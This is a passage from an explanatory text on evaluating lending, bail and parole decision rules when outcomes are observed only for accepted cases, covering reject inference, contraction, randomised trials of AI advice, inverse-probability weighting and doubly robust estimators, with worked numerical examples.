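Statisticians also use the reverse of Heckman's variable, called a shadow variable, which predicts the outcome but has no separate influence on acceptance. Suppose accepted borrowers who defaulted had lived at their address for 20 months on average, and those who repaid had lived there for 60. If the refused applicants averaged 50 months, about a quarter of them would have defaulted, because 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50.

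In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined an earlier study, which Bücker had co-written, that used time at address in this way. The data came from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applications. The earlier study used time at address because it had no detectable effect on acceptance, but it hardly predicted default either. The study estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for a good risk as for a bad one with the same recorded facts. Bücker's reanalysis found that the data were compatible with anything from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times.

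None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked as a shadow variable, nor would any of the six that Bücker examined in 1.8 million applications to Lending Club, an American online lender. Bücker proves that if a lender's score makes the best use of the recorded facts, it will include any fact that helps predict default, and a fact that the lender uses cannot be a shadow variable. The main exception is a fact that is related to default in a way the score cannot represent. For example, both very young and very old applicants may be risky, but the score may only allow risk to rise or fall in a straight line with age.

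Heckman's method has the opposite problem. A lender that cares only about default has no reason to base decisions on a variable that doesn't predict it. A suitable variable therefore usually has to come from outside the lending rule, such as the branch's budget.

### Treating experts' agreement as an answer

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest learning from the cases that experts consistently refuse. They model the experts' decisions to find cases with an estimated acceptance probability below 5%. They then give these cases the outcome the experts evidently expected, and train on them together with the observed outcomes.

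The researchers tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 47,305 children. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and whether a child was later placed outside the home is known only for those calls. Adding the experts' implied answers did not change overall accuracy, probably because staff dismissed few calls with near-certainty. The researchers also created partly artificial data in which confident dismissals were always right. A model trained only on investigated calls overestimated the risk of many dismissed calls, and adding the implied answers largely corrected this. This shows that the method works when the experts are right, but an overseer may need to check whether they are.

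The officers refused all 100 of the lender's applicants with a past bankruptcy, so the method would label them all as defaulters, although 65 would have repaid. The new model would then predict near-certain default for anyone with a past bankruptcy, and it would appear to have learned this from data.

Experts can also agree for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that human decision-makers often consider much more than the outcome a model predicts. For example, loan officers might refuse every request for a very small loan because the paperwork costs more than the interest would bring in. They would agree perfectly, but it would still be wrong to label those applicants "would default".

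### Guessing the labels and refitting

Another approach uses a model's own predictions as labels for the unseen cases, refits the model and repeats. This adds no information by itself. The lender's model predicts a 6% default rate for refused salaried applicants, so the lender counts each one as 0.06 of a default. The refitted model predicts 6% again, although the true rate is 10%. Repeating the process can also make the model worse. Bücker cites 2026 work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that reject inference over repeated retraining can raise accuracy while causing a collapse in recall, the share of target cases that a model catches.

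Chang and Wiens add an assumption about how the labels went missing. Their method is designed for medical records that count untested patients as healthy. It is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting a model to them.

1. Train one model on tested patients to predict illness, and another on all patients to predict who gets a test.
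2. Label tested patients with their real results and untested patients with the first model's predictions.
3. Refit the illness model to these labels, with a penalty that pushes down the predicted risk of untested patients. The push is stronger for patients whom doctors would usually test, to offset the inflated risk that ordinary training gives to heavily tested groups.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the predictions settle.

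The paper measures accuracy by the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In simulations where doctors tested a quarter of patients, the new method typically scored 0.79. Treating untested patients as healthy scored 0.66, and training only on tested patients scored highest, at 0.82. But the new method was more consistent across different simulated patterns of illness, with a worst score of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for training only on tested patients. On hospital records of 5,301 patients, with simulated testing decisions, it scored 0.62 at predicting sepsis, close to the 0.63 of a model trained on every patient's label.

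Where doctors never test, the penalty vanishes and the method learns nothing. Suppose the method is applied to the bankrupt applicants, whose true risk of default is 35%, and the first model estimates that risk at 15%. That estimate becomes their label, a flexible model reproduces it, and the procedure settles at 15%. If the first estimate had been 60%, the procedure would have settled at 60%.

### Adding facts from outside the records

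If the lender knew that 14.5% of all its applicants would default, the equation in the first section would give a default rate of 25% for refused applicants. Balachandar and colleagues use this kind of domain constraint, an outside fact or assumption that narrows the possible answers, to predict breast cancer.

The researchers studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under at the start. About half had a mammogram over the next ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with cancer. National statistics suggested an overall rate of 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested women. The researchers built the overall rate into a model that, like Heckman's, allows unrecorded facts to affect both testing and illness. They also assumed that certain recorded facts, such as height, affect testing only through the risk of cancer.

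Some untested women attended a later visit, which allowed a partial check of the model's predictions. Of those the model placed in the highest-risk fifth, 4.1% had cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% in the lowest-risk fifth. Without the known total, the model's estimates of risk rose and then fell with age, contrary to medical evidence. This happened because doctors rarely test younger women, and those they do test are at unusually high risk.

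A small error in the overall rate can cause a large error in the estimate for the unseen cases. If the true overall rate among these women were 1.6% instead of 2%, the implied rate among the untested would fall from about 1% to less than 0.2%. A lender that used a national default rate of 12% would estimate the default rate among its refused applicants at 17% instead of 25%. Even a correct overall rate does not show which kinds of applicants would default. The lender's 75 missing defaults could be 10 salaried, 30 self-employed and 35 bankrupt applicants, or 30, 40 and 5 respectively.

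### Why modelling cannot replace overlap

Suppose the lender knew that exactly 110 of its 900 salaried and self-employed applicants would default. The 100 bankrupt applicants could add anywhere from 0 to 100 defaults, so the overall rate could be anything from 11% to 21%. No model and no amount of data on other applicants could narrow that range, because the lender made no loans to the bankrupt applicants. Any single figure for them depends on an assumption, such as that their default risk follows a particular formula or that the officers were right to refuse them.

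A slight overlap between accepted and rejected cases is better than none, but estimates that rely on it are imprecise. The German bank Bücker studied accepted 63.4% of existing customers and only 6.5% of new ones. After reweighting, one accepted applicant had to stand for 307 applications, and the 4,000 accepted applicants carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Leaving out new customers improves these figures a lot, but those customers are the ones the bank most needs to learn about.

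For existing customers only, Bücker also tried the weaker assumption that, among people with the same recorded facts, a good risk is at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one. Nine characteristics had looked like reliable predictors of repayment among accepted customers. Under the weaker assumption, Bücker could confirm the direction of the effect for only one of them, the worst class of credit-bureau rating.

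## Can a new decision rule be tested on decisions that others made?

Some questions about a new rule involve only cases that the old decision-maker accepted, so an overseer can answer them without filling in missing outcomes. Suppose the lender considers a rule that keeps its old decisions but refuses every self-employed applicant. The lender accepted 200 self-employed people, of whom 40 defaulted and 160 repaid, so the new rule would have prevented 40 defaults and turned away 160 good customers. But the lender cannot test a rule that accepts the 100 people with a past bankruptcy, because it has no outcomes for them.

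Past data can therefore test changes from acceptance to refusal (D = 1, D′ = 0) but not changes from refusal to acceptance (D = 0, D′ = 1). A rule that accepts fewer people overall is not always testable, because it may still accept some people whom the old decision-maker refused.

### Contraction

*Contraction* uses only observed outcomes to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced the method for situations where several people decide similar cases and some accept more of them than others.

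Suppose two bail judges each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss theirs. To test an algorithm, an analyst uses it to pick the ten riskiest of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released. Seven of those ten missed court. Detaining all ten would have left 80 people free, the same number the strict judge released, but with 11 missed court dates instead of 14.

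The algorithm never releases anyone whom the lenient judge detained, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how a detained defendant would have behaved. The comparison is valid even if the judges relied on facts missing from the data. It does require the two judges to hear similar cases, which is roughly true where the court's timetable determines which judge hears each case. If the lenient judge handled only minor offences, the algorithm might look good merely because it started with safer defendants. The judges must also differ in leniency, or there is no stricter judge to compare the algorithm with.

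Contraction can't test a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge. In this example, it can't evaluate a rule that releases 95 people, or one that releases any of the ten whom the lenient judge detained. This gap is small for bail but can be large elsewhere. Laqueur and Copus (2022) point out in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* that if the most lenient member of a parole board approves 40% of cases, contraction provides no direct check on the other 60%.

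The result depends on the lenient judge as well as the algorithm. That judge may have detained ten very risky people because of something nobody recorded, and the algorithm might have released some of them if it had worked alone.

### Bail decisions in New York City

The best-known use of contraction is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a required court date. New York law required judges to consider only this risk, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict it. They call this outcome "crime" for short, but their main results for the city are about missed court dates.

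The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It used defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, and learned from the outcomes of released defendants. To compare it with the judges, the researchers grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. Within these groups, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

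The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. If these stricter judges had chosen their extra detainees from the defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, the reduction would have been 20.1%. The algorithm could have achieved the same 9.9% reduction by detaining only 2.8 percentage points more defendants. The stricter judges could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

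The researchers then checked whether this result depended on the most lenient judges being unusually good at noticing unrecorded signs of risk. If they were, the people they released should have behaved better than people with similar records released by stricter judges. A model trained only on the lenient judges' releases would then underestimate the risk of the people stricter judges released. But its predictions were about right on average for every group of stricter judges.

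### What if the algorithm made every decision?

Contraction tests only extra detentions. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy in which the algorithm ranked all defendants and chose whom to release. This policy would free some people whom the judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants whom the judges had released. In the published version of the study, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated that the policy could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9%, from 26% of defendants to about 15%, without increasing crime.

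These estimates could be too high if judges had detained people for good reasons missing from the data. To see how much this mattered, the researchers made the extreme assumption that everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. Even then, the algorithm's estimated gains were roughly 14% less crime (58% of the original reduction) or 19% less jailing (44% of the original reduction). Gains remained because many of them came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, whose outcomes were already in the data.

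Another test suggests that the judges' unrecorded information often misled them. The researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. They then took the people whom the lenient judges had released and detained those with the highest predicted chance of being detained by a judge first. This achieved the 9.9% reduction in missed court dates with 4.7 points of extra detention, compared with 6.6 points for the judges. The model did better than the judges even though it had no information about the defendants' demeanour or anything else that only a judge could see.

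Judges might still have had aims that the algorithm ignored, but the simulated policy that kept the release rate constant also reduced rearrests by 11.1%. Preventing any increase in the numbers of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail barely reduced its benefits. The simulation assumes that judges would always follow the algorithm, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe as a way to measure the possible gains, not as a forecast.

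The researchers repeated the simulation with records of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large American urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Here crime meant missing court or being rearrested. The algorithm could have reduced crime by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing by 24.5% at the same crime rate. These results make it less likely that New York was a special case. But the national data did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not use contraction and had to rely more heavily on the filled-in outcomes.

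### Judges as instruments

Like the branch budget in the previous section, the near-random assignment of judges is an instrument, meaning that it affects acceptance but not the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) analyses how much such an instrument can reveal about the missing outcomes.

With the two judges from the contraction example, the formula for an exact answer divides the difference in missed court dates by the difference in releases:

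(0.18 − 0.14) / (0.90 − 0.80) = 40%

If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, 40% is the rate of missed court dates among the extra ten people the lenient judge releases. Using it as the rate for all 100 defendants requires the much stronger assumption that, among people who look alike on paper, how much a lenient judge raises someone's chance of release is unrelated to that person's risk. That assumption is clearly wrong here, because even if all ten people the lenient judge detained would have missed court, the total would be only 28 out of 100.

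Chen and colleagues prove that the exact formula works only under an assumption of this kind, which they consider too strong for many real cases. The assumption holds if the data contain every fact that helps predict the outcome, but then unrecorded information is no longer a problem and the analyst has much less need for an instrument.

Without that assumption, the judges' records still give a range. The lenient judge's cases show that between 18% and 28% of defendants would miss court, while the strict judge's cases allow anything from 14% to 34%. Because defendants are randomly assigned to judges, both ranges describe the same population, and the true rate must lie in both. In this example, the strict judge's cases don't narrow the lenient judge's range.

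A strict judge who was better at identifying risky defendants could narrow the range. Suppose only five of the 80 defendants the strict judge released had missed court. The other 75 returned, so at least 75 of every 100 defendants would return if released, and the upper limit would fall from 28% to 25%. The lower limit would still come from the lenient judge's 18 missed court dates.

Chen and colleagues use such ranges to train a classifier to minimise its worst-case error. They tested it on 10,459 home loan applications with known outcomes, simulating ten loan officers and hiding the outcomes of applicants those officers refused. The worst-case method outperformed the exact formula even in simulations where the formula's assumption held, probably because the formula requires estimating a ratio, and that estimate can be unstable, especially when the officers accept similar numbers of people.

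An analyst who wants a single figure could instead extend the trend across judges. Going from 80 releases to 90 added four missed court dates. If releasing the last ten people added four more, the overall rate would be 22%. This estimate is still a guess, but it is safer when some judges release nearly everyone, because fewer outcomes are then missing. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the assignment of New York judges to correct algorithms for the fact that outcomes are seen only after release. They report that this made the predictions more accurate and let them remove differences in how the algorithms treated white and Black defendants with the same underlying risk.

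### Following people who were refused parole

Sometimes the missing outcomes can be observed later. Laqueur and Copus studied the New York State Parole Board, which approved about one in five applications between 2012 and 2015. They trained a model on 4,168 men released on parole, then tested it on 6,784 men whom the board had refused and who left prison when their sentences expired. They couldn't use contraction because their data did not identify the board members who heard each case.

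The model's predictions of arrest for any offence within three years were about right for these men. It predicted that 9% would be arrested for a violent felony, but 11.7% were. The board, or whatever else determined its choices, had therefore selected people who were somewhat more dangerous than they looked in the data.

The men had typically spent about nine more months in prison after their last hearing, so they might have become less dangerous by the time they left. Laqueur and Copus looked for signs that a longer wait reduced arrests and found none. Their test could not include people serving life sentences who were still in prison, because those sentences don't expire.

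Another check used parole decisions from 2017, when the board's approval rate rose from 20% to 31% although the recorded characteristics of prisoners had hardly changed. The model predicted that 15% of the people paroled that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the whole difference came from people the board would previously have refused, their risk of arrest was about 50% higher than predicted. The predicted and actual arrest rates for violent felonies were both about 3%.

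Laqueur and Copus used these errors to choose a margin of safety. They estimate that the board could have approved 49% of cases instead of 20% without raising either arrest rate, even if everyone refused parole were twice as risky as predicted. This does not prove that the board misjudged risk, since the law also allowed it to consider factors like the seriousness of the original crime. But it is stronger evidence than a prediction alone, because the researchers measured the model's errors for thousands of people whom the board had refused.

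### What the data show without any guesses

Suppose the lender has no later records and assumes nothing about the 300 people it refused. It knows of 70 defaults among its 1,000 applicants. The refused applicants could add from 0 to 300 more, so the default rate for all applicants lies between 7% and 37%. The true rate of 14.5% is inside this range. The range is 30 percentage points wide, which equals the share of applicants the lender refused.

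The range can be narrower when the lender compares two rules, because only the cases they decide differently matter. To make the comparison, it needs a measure of error that counts both kinds of mistake. Let a wrong acceptance cost 1 and a wrong refusal cost ℓ. The average cost of a rule's mistakes is then

error = P(accept and Y = 1) + ℓ × P(refuse and Y = 0)

Turning away someone who would repay is as bad as lending to someone who defaults if ℓ = 1, and half as bad if ℓ = 0.5.

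Now suppose the new rule accepts the 100 salaried applicants whom the lender refused, and makes the same decision as the lender about everyone else. If all 100 would default, the error rises by 0.1. If all 100 would repay, it falls by 0.1ℓ. The distance between these extremes is (1 + ℓ) × 0.1. In general, the width of the range is

(1 + ℓ) × P(D = 0, D′ = 1)

In the example, 10 of the 100 would default and 90 would repay, so with ℓ = 1 the error would fall by 0.08. The lender can tell from its own records only that the change lies between −0.1 and +0.1.

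If the new rule also refuses some applicants the lender accepted, the lender can use their repayment records to calculate exactly how much those refusals change the error. This amount moves the range up or down without widening it. If the entire range then falls above or below zero, the lender can tell which rule is better despite the missing outcomes.

### Testing whether AI advice helps

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves that a randomised trial can measure exactly how much AI advice changes the error of human decisions. Researchers randomly choose the cases in which a judge sees the AI's recommendation, and the judge always makes the final decision to release or detain the person.

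The table gives an invented example. G is the unknown number of defendants, out of every 1,000, who would return to court if released.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and missed court | 150 | 156 | +6 |
| Released and returned | 600 | 624 | +24 |
| Detained but would have returned | G − 600 | G − 624 | −24 |

Random assignment makes G the same in both groups, apart from chance, so G cancels when we compare them and we don't need to know its value. Judges with advice released 24 more people who returned, so they must have detained 24 fewer people who would have returned. If both mistakes are equally bad, the advice prevented 24 − 6 = 18 mistakes per 1,000 cases. If a wrong detention is only a quarter as bad as a wrong release, the advice made no difference overall.

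In the notation used here, the change in error is

[P(D = 1, Y = 1 with advice) − P(D = 1, Y = 1 without)] − ℓ × [P(D = 1, Y = 0 with advice) − P(D = 1, Y = 0 without)]

Every term concerns people whom the judges released, so the trial provides all the data needed. D'Amour shows that an organisation can also calculate the result from two figures it may already have, its acceptance rate and its failure rate (here, accepted cases with bad outcomes as a share of all cases). The change in error equals (1 + ℓ) times the change in the failure rate, minus ℓ times the change in the acceptance rate. In the example with ℓ = 1, that is 2 × 0.006 − 0.030 = −0.018.

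The cancellation would fail if a judge told a defendant that a computer had rated them dangerous, and this changed how the defendant behaved. Advice in one case must also not influence decisions in others. The trial measures only the difference between the groups, not how many mistakes either group made in total.

### Testing an AI that would act alone

The cancellation doesn't work for an AI acting alone, because the AI didn't decide any of the cases in the trial by itself. But an analyst can calculate what the AI would have decided in each old case and then apply the range from the lending example. The only unknown outcomes that matter are those of people the judge refused to release and the AI would have released.

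Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases someone without a deposit. Here D = 1 means a signature bond, which the paper codes as 0. Y is how the person would behave after release on a signature bond. Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, since some people pay it.

The AI was the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history. It rates the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a further formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. In 943 cases, the judge decided without seeing it:

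| | Score recommends a signature bond (D′ = 1) | Score recommends cash bail (D′ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gave a signature bond (D = 1) | 510 | 195 |
| Judge required cash bail (D = 0) | 89 | 149 |

Only the 89 people in the lower left cell make the comparison uncertain. They are 9.4% of the cases, so if both mistakes are equally bad, the range has a width of 2 × 0.094, or about 0.19.

Even a range this wide can show whether the score or the judge makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that 10 of the 195 people in the upper right cell committed a violent crime after release (an invented figure, close to the 5% rate in the trial). Following the score would have meant requiring cash bail from all 195, correctly for those 10 and unnecessarily for the other 185. In the best case for the score, none of the 89 people in the lower left cell would have committed a violent crime if released, and following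 the score would have spared them unnecessary bail. The score would still have made 185 − 10 − 89 = 86 more mistakes than the judge. In the worst case, all 89 would have committed violent crimes, and the score would have made 185 − 10 + 89 = 264 more mistakes. The score's error rate would therefore be between 9 and 28 percentage points higher than the judge's.

Both groups in the trial can help narrow the range, as the two bail judges did above. Among the people the AI would release, the analyst takes the good outcomes from whichever group has more of them, and does the same for the bad outcomes. D'Amour notes that this gives a narrower range than the earlier approach, which compared the AI only with the most lenient decision-maker.

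### What the Dane County trial found

The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. Seeing the score slightly increased how often judges agreed with it, from 69.9% of cases to 75.5%, but did not significantly change their error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

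The score acting alone would have required unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judges did, while the number of people wrongly released generally did not differ significantly. Whether this makes the score worse overall depends on ℓ, which is how bad an unnecessary cash bail is relative to releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses a court date. For violent crime, the judges were clearly better if ℓ is at least 0.35. For missed court dates, they were clearly better only if ℓ is at least 1.63. The data did not clearly favour the score at any value of ℓ tested, from 0.01 to 100.

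They also tested Llama 3, an openly available language model released in 2024. They gave it the same facts about each person that the score used, asked it to act as a Dane County judge, and recorded whether it chose release or cash bail. It, too, would have required unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judges did, without a significant difference in wrong releases. They tested one older model with one prompt and no training on local outcomes, so the result doesn't show how a current model would perform. But anyone with the data could test a newer model on the same cases without running another trial.

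### Why New York and Dane County give different answers

The New York study suggests that an algorithm could greatly improve bail decisions, but the Dane County trial found no clear benefit from one. The results are compatible because the studies tested different algorithms in different ways.

New York's algorithm was trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases, and the simulation set its cut-off to match either the judges' release rate or the crime rate under their decisions. The simulation therefore measured how well the algorithm could rank defendants. Dane County's score used a much simpler formula with its own cut-offs, and it recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases in the table, while the judge required it in 25%. Some of the score's extra mistakes came from recommending cash bail more often, and might have occurred even if it ranked people well.

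The measure of error also penalised strict recommendations heavily. Cash bail reduces expected error only if the person's risk of committing a violent crime exceeds ℓ / (1 + ℓ), which is 50% when both mistakes are equally bad. Few people have a risk that high, so almost every recommendation of cash bail then increases expected error. A county that worried much more about violent crime would choose a lower ℓ. At ℓ = 0.1, for example, cash bail would reduce expected error for anyone with a risk above 9%, and neither the judges nor the score is clearly better in the data.

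The score might have been more useful with a more lenient cut-off, but there is little sign that the benefit would have been large. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best simple rule for when a judge should follow the score, using new crimes as the outcome. The rule they found improved the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 percentage points over never following the score.

Local practices differed too. New York judges were supposed to consider only the risk of missing court, and they already received a recommendation from a six-item checklist. The New York study counted people who paid bail as released, while the Dane County analysis counted only signature bonds as acceptance. Small benefits were also harder to detect in the Dane County analysis because it had fewer than 2,000 cases.

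The biggest difference is that New York's headline figures assume the algorithm's ranking determines every release, while Dane County's judges could ignore the score and often did. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI in criminal courts and found that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They stress that an algorithm that predicts better than judges may still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

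Judges sometimes change their decisions in response to advice. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which 8 of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines. Those judges then followed the recommendations much more often than the others did. The experiment doesn't show that advice reduces judges' mistakes.

The Dane County results are a more reliable measure of the effect of that score's advice, because they don't depend on guesses about unseen outcomes. The New York results are better evidence that judges often rank defendants badly and that a well-trained algorithm could do better. A trial that gave New York's algorithm to randomly chosen judges could measure the effect of its advice. Measuring exactly how well the algorithm would perform alone would require releasing some of the people whom judges would have detained.

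## How does recorded randomness make an estimate unbiased?

A lender can learn how often refused applicants would default by lending to a few of them at random. If it records each applicant's chance of getting a loan, those few loans are enough for an unbiased estimate of the default rate among all applicants. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions, although any single estimate may be too high or too low.

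### A lottery among refused applicants

The lender's rule accepts 700 of its 1,000 applicants and refuses 300. Suppose a computer gives each of the 300 a 5% chance of a loan anyway. About 15 of them get one, and 4 of those default. Because each had a 5% chance, each counts as 20 refused applicants, and the 4 defaults count as 80. Adding the 70 defaults among the 700 gives an estimated default rate of (70 + 80) / 1,000 = 15.0%, compared with a true rate of 14.5%.

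Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. A case that had probability p of being seen counts as 1/p cases, so the 700 applicants who were certain to get a loan count once each. With n applicants, and pᵢ as the acceptance probability of applicant i, the formula is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ Dᵢ Yᵢ / pᵢ

The proof that this is unbiased takes one applicant at a time. Yᵢ is fixed, even if nobody knows it. With probability pᵢ the applicant gets a loan and contributes Yᵢ / pᵢ to the sum. Otherwise the contribution is zero. The average contribution is therefore

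pᵢ × (Yᵢ / pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = Yᵢ

Adding up these averages and dividing by n gives the true default rate.

The proof assumes nothing about how risk depends on income, age or anything else. The officers' unrecorded hunches don't bias the estimate either, because they had no effect on the lottery. Reject inference by reweighting uses the same formula but estimates the probabilities from old records, so such hunches can bias it. The proof does require every pᵢ to be above zero and the lottery to be unrelated to how applicants would behave.

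The payments company Stripe has used such a lottery to check its fraud model. Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a rule that blocks payments with a risk score above 50 but lets 5% of them through at random. In his invented example, 4,000 of the 5,000 payments let through are fraudulent. Counting each one 20 times gives an estimate of about 80,000 frauds among all payments above 50. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50, so the model catches 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Stripe could also train its next model on the payments that went through, giving those from the lottery the same weight of 20. Auditors can use the same weighting method when they sample unflagged cases, and developers can use it to rebalance a reward model's training data.

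### How the error shrinks

With so few random loans, luck matters a lot. Each default in the lottery moves the lender's estimate by two percentage points, and there is a 2% chance that none of the 75 would-be defaulters gets a loan, which would put the estimate at 7%. The standard error, a measure of the typical size of the error, is

√(75 × (1 − p) / p) / 1,000

| Chance of a loan for refused applicants | Expected random loans | Weight of each | Standard error (percentage points) |
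|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 100 | 8.6 |
| 5% | 15 | 20 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 60 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 150 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 300 | 1 | 0 |

A lottery can be too small to be useful. With a 1% chance, the typical error is almost twice the 4.5-point bias that comes from ignoring refused applicants. But the lottery's error shrinks as the number of applicants grows, while the bias remains. With 100,000 applicants and a 5% chance, the standard error falls to 0.38 points.

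The chance of being let through can vary between payments. Manapat recommends letting more payments through just above the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. Each payment then has its own weight. The same records can show how the model would perform with a different cut-off, such as 62.

### Testing a new policy on an old policy's log

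Many systems choose among more than two actions. Suppose a help desk's software picks one of three replies to a customer, and the log records whether that reply solved the problem. The company wants to know how well a new policy would do, without having to run it.

| Reply | Old policy's probability | New policy's probability | Weight (new ÷ old) | Times used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
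| A | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 800 | 480 |
| B | 15% | 30% | 2 | 150 | 105 |
| C | 5% | 50% | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The old policy solved 625 problems out of 1,000. Each solved problem now counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would choose that reply, so the estimate for the new policy is (480 × 0.25 + 105 × 2 + 40 × 10) / 1,000 = 73%. In general,

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [π′(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

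where xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ the action taken, rᵢ its result, π the old policy and π′ the new one.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reports a test of this method on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For five weeks, the engine randomly raised or lowered the score that advertisements needed for a prominent position. From the resulting 22 million search pages, the researchers estimated the effect of lowering the required score by about 18%. They also tested that change on separate traffic, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

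People can use one log to test many policies, including ones nobody had thought of when the data was collected. According to *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016), testing a billion policies takes about as much data as 21 ordinary trials that each run a policy live. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but it also grows as the smallest probability in the log approaches zero.

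A log is most useful when the old policy often chose the actions that the new one favours. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a service with 10,000 items to recommend and a new policy that picks among the best ten. A log of 1,000 recommendations spread over the ten items that a rough estimate ranked highest was about as informative as 100,000 recommendations spread evenly over all the items.

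### Adding a prediction

A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model's predictions. It starts with a predicted outcome for every case and then uses the observed cases to correct the predictions. For the lender, with mᵢ as the predicted chance that applicant i defaults, it is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [mᵢ + Dᵢ (Yᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ]

Suppose the model predicts that 10% of the 300 refused applicants would default, when the true rate is 25%. It predicts 30 defaults among all 300, and 1.5 among the 15 who are randomly given loans. On average, 3.75 of those 15 will default, which is 2.25 more than predicted. Because 1 in 20 of the refused applicants got a loan, we multiply this difference by 20 and add the resulting 45 defaults to the original 30, for an average estimate of 75, the true number.

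Now suppose the predictions are right, but the lender recorded the chance of a loan as 4% when it was really 5%. Each shortfall then counts 25 times instead of 20. The estimate is still correct on average, because correct predictions have an average shortfall of zero.

| Average estimate of defaults among the 300 (truth: 75) | Probability recorded correctly | Probability recorded as 4% |
|---|---|---|
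| Predictions alone, at 10% | 30 | 30 |
| Weights alone | 75 | 94 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 10% | 75 | 86 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 25% | 75 | 75 |

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) proves that the bias is the average product of the two errors, so it is zero if either error is zero. In the third row, the weights are 25% too large and the predictions are 15 points too low, so the estimate is wrong by 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 points, or about 11 defaults out of 300. The proof assumes that the developers fit the predictions on separate data.

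A lender that runs its own lottery knows the probabilities exactly, so it would use predictions mainly to reduce noise. Even the poor 10% prediction reduces the standard error from 3.8 to 3.5 points. Knowing the true default rate for each kind of applicant would reduce it only to 3.2, because nobody can tell which individuals will default. Dudík and colleagues compared the methods on nine public data sets with known answers, hiding the result of every action except one chosen at random. Estimates from predictions alone were clearly biased, while those from weights alone and from the doubly robust method were not. The doubly robust estimates also varied less than those from weights alone.

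### Clipping large weights

In the help desk's log, the 40 successes with reply C account for more than half of the estimate. If reply C had happened to solve five more problems, the estimate would have risen from 73% to 78%. Analysts often limit this kind of noise by clipping the weights, which means capping them or dropping the cases with the largest ones.

Clipping makes the estimate biased again. If the company caps the weights at 5, the estimate for the new policy falls to (120 + 210 + 200) / 1,000 = 53%. The new policy looks worse than the old one, which solved 62.5% of problems, although it is better.

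*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* shows how to bound this bias. Suppose the company drops all the cases with reply C, which leaves an estimate of 33%. The remaining weights average (800 × 0.25 + 150 × 2) / 1,000 = 0.5, whereas a complete set would average 1. So half of the new policy's decisions are missing from the estimate. The success rate is therefore between 33%, if none of those decisions would solve the problem, and 83%, if all of them would.

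This range, which comes from dropped cases, is separate from the usual margin of error. More data from the same policy would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't narrow this range much. To narrow the range, the company needs to try reply C more often.

### What to record when the system decides

The method needs four things for each decision:

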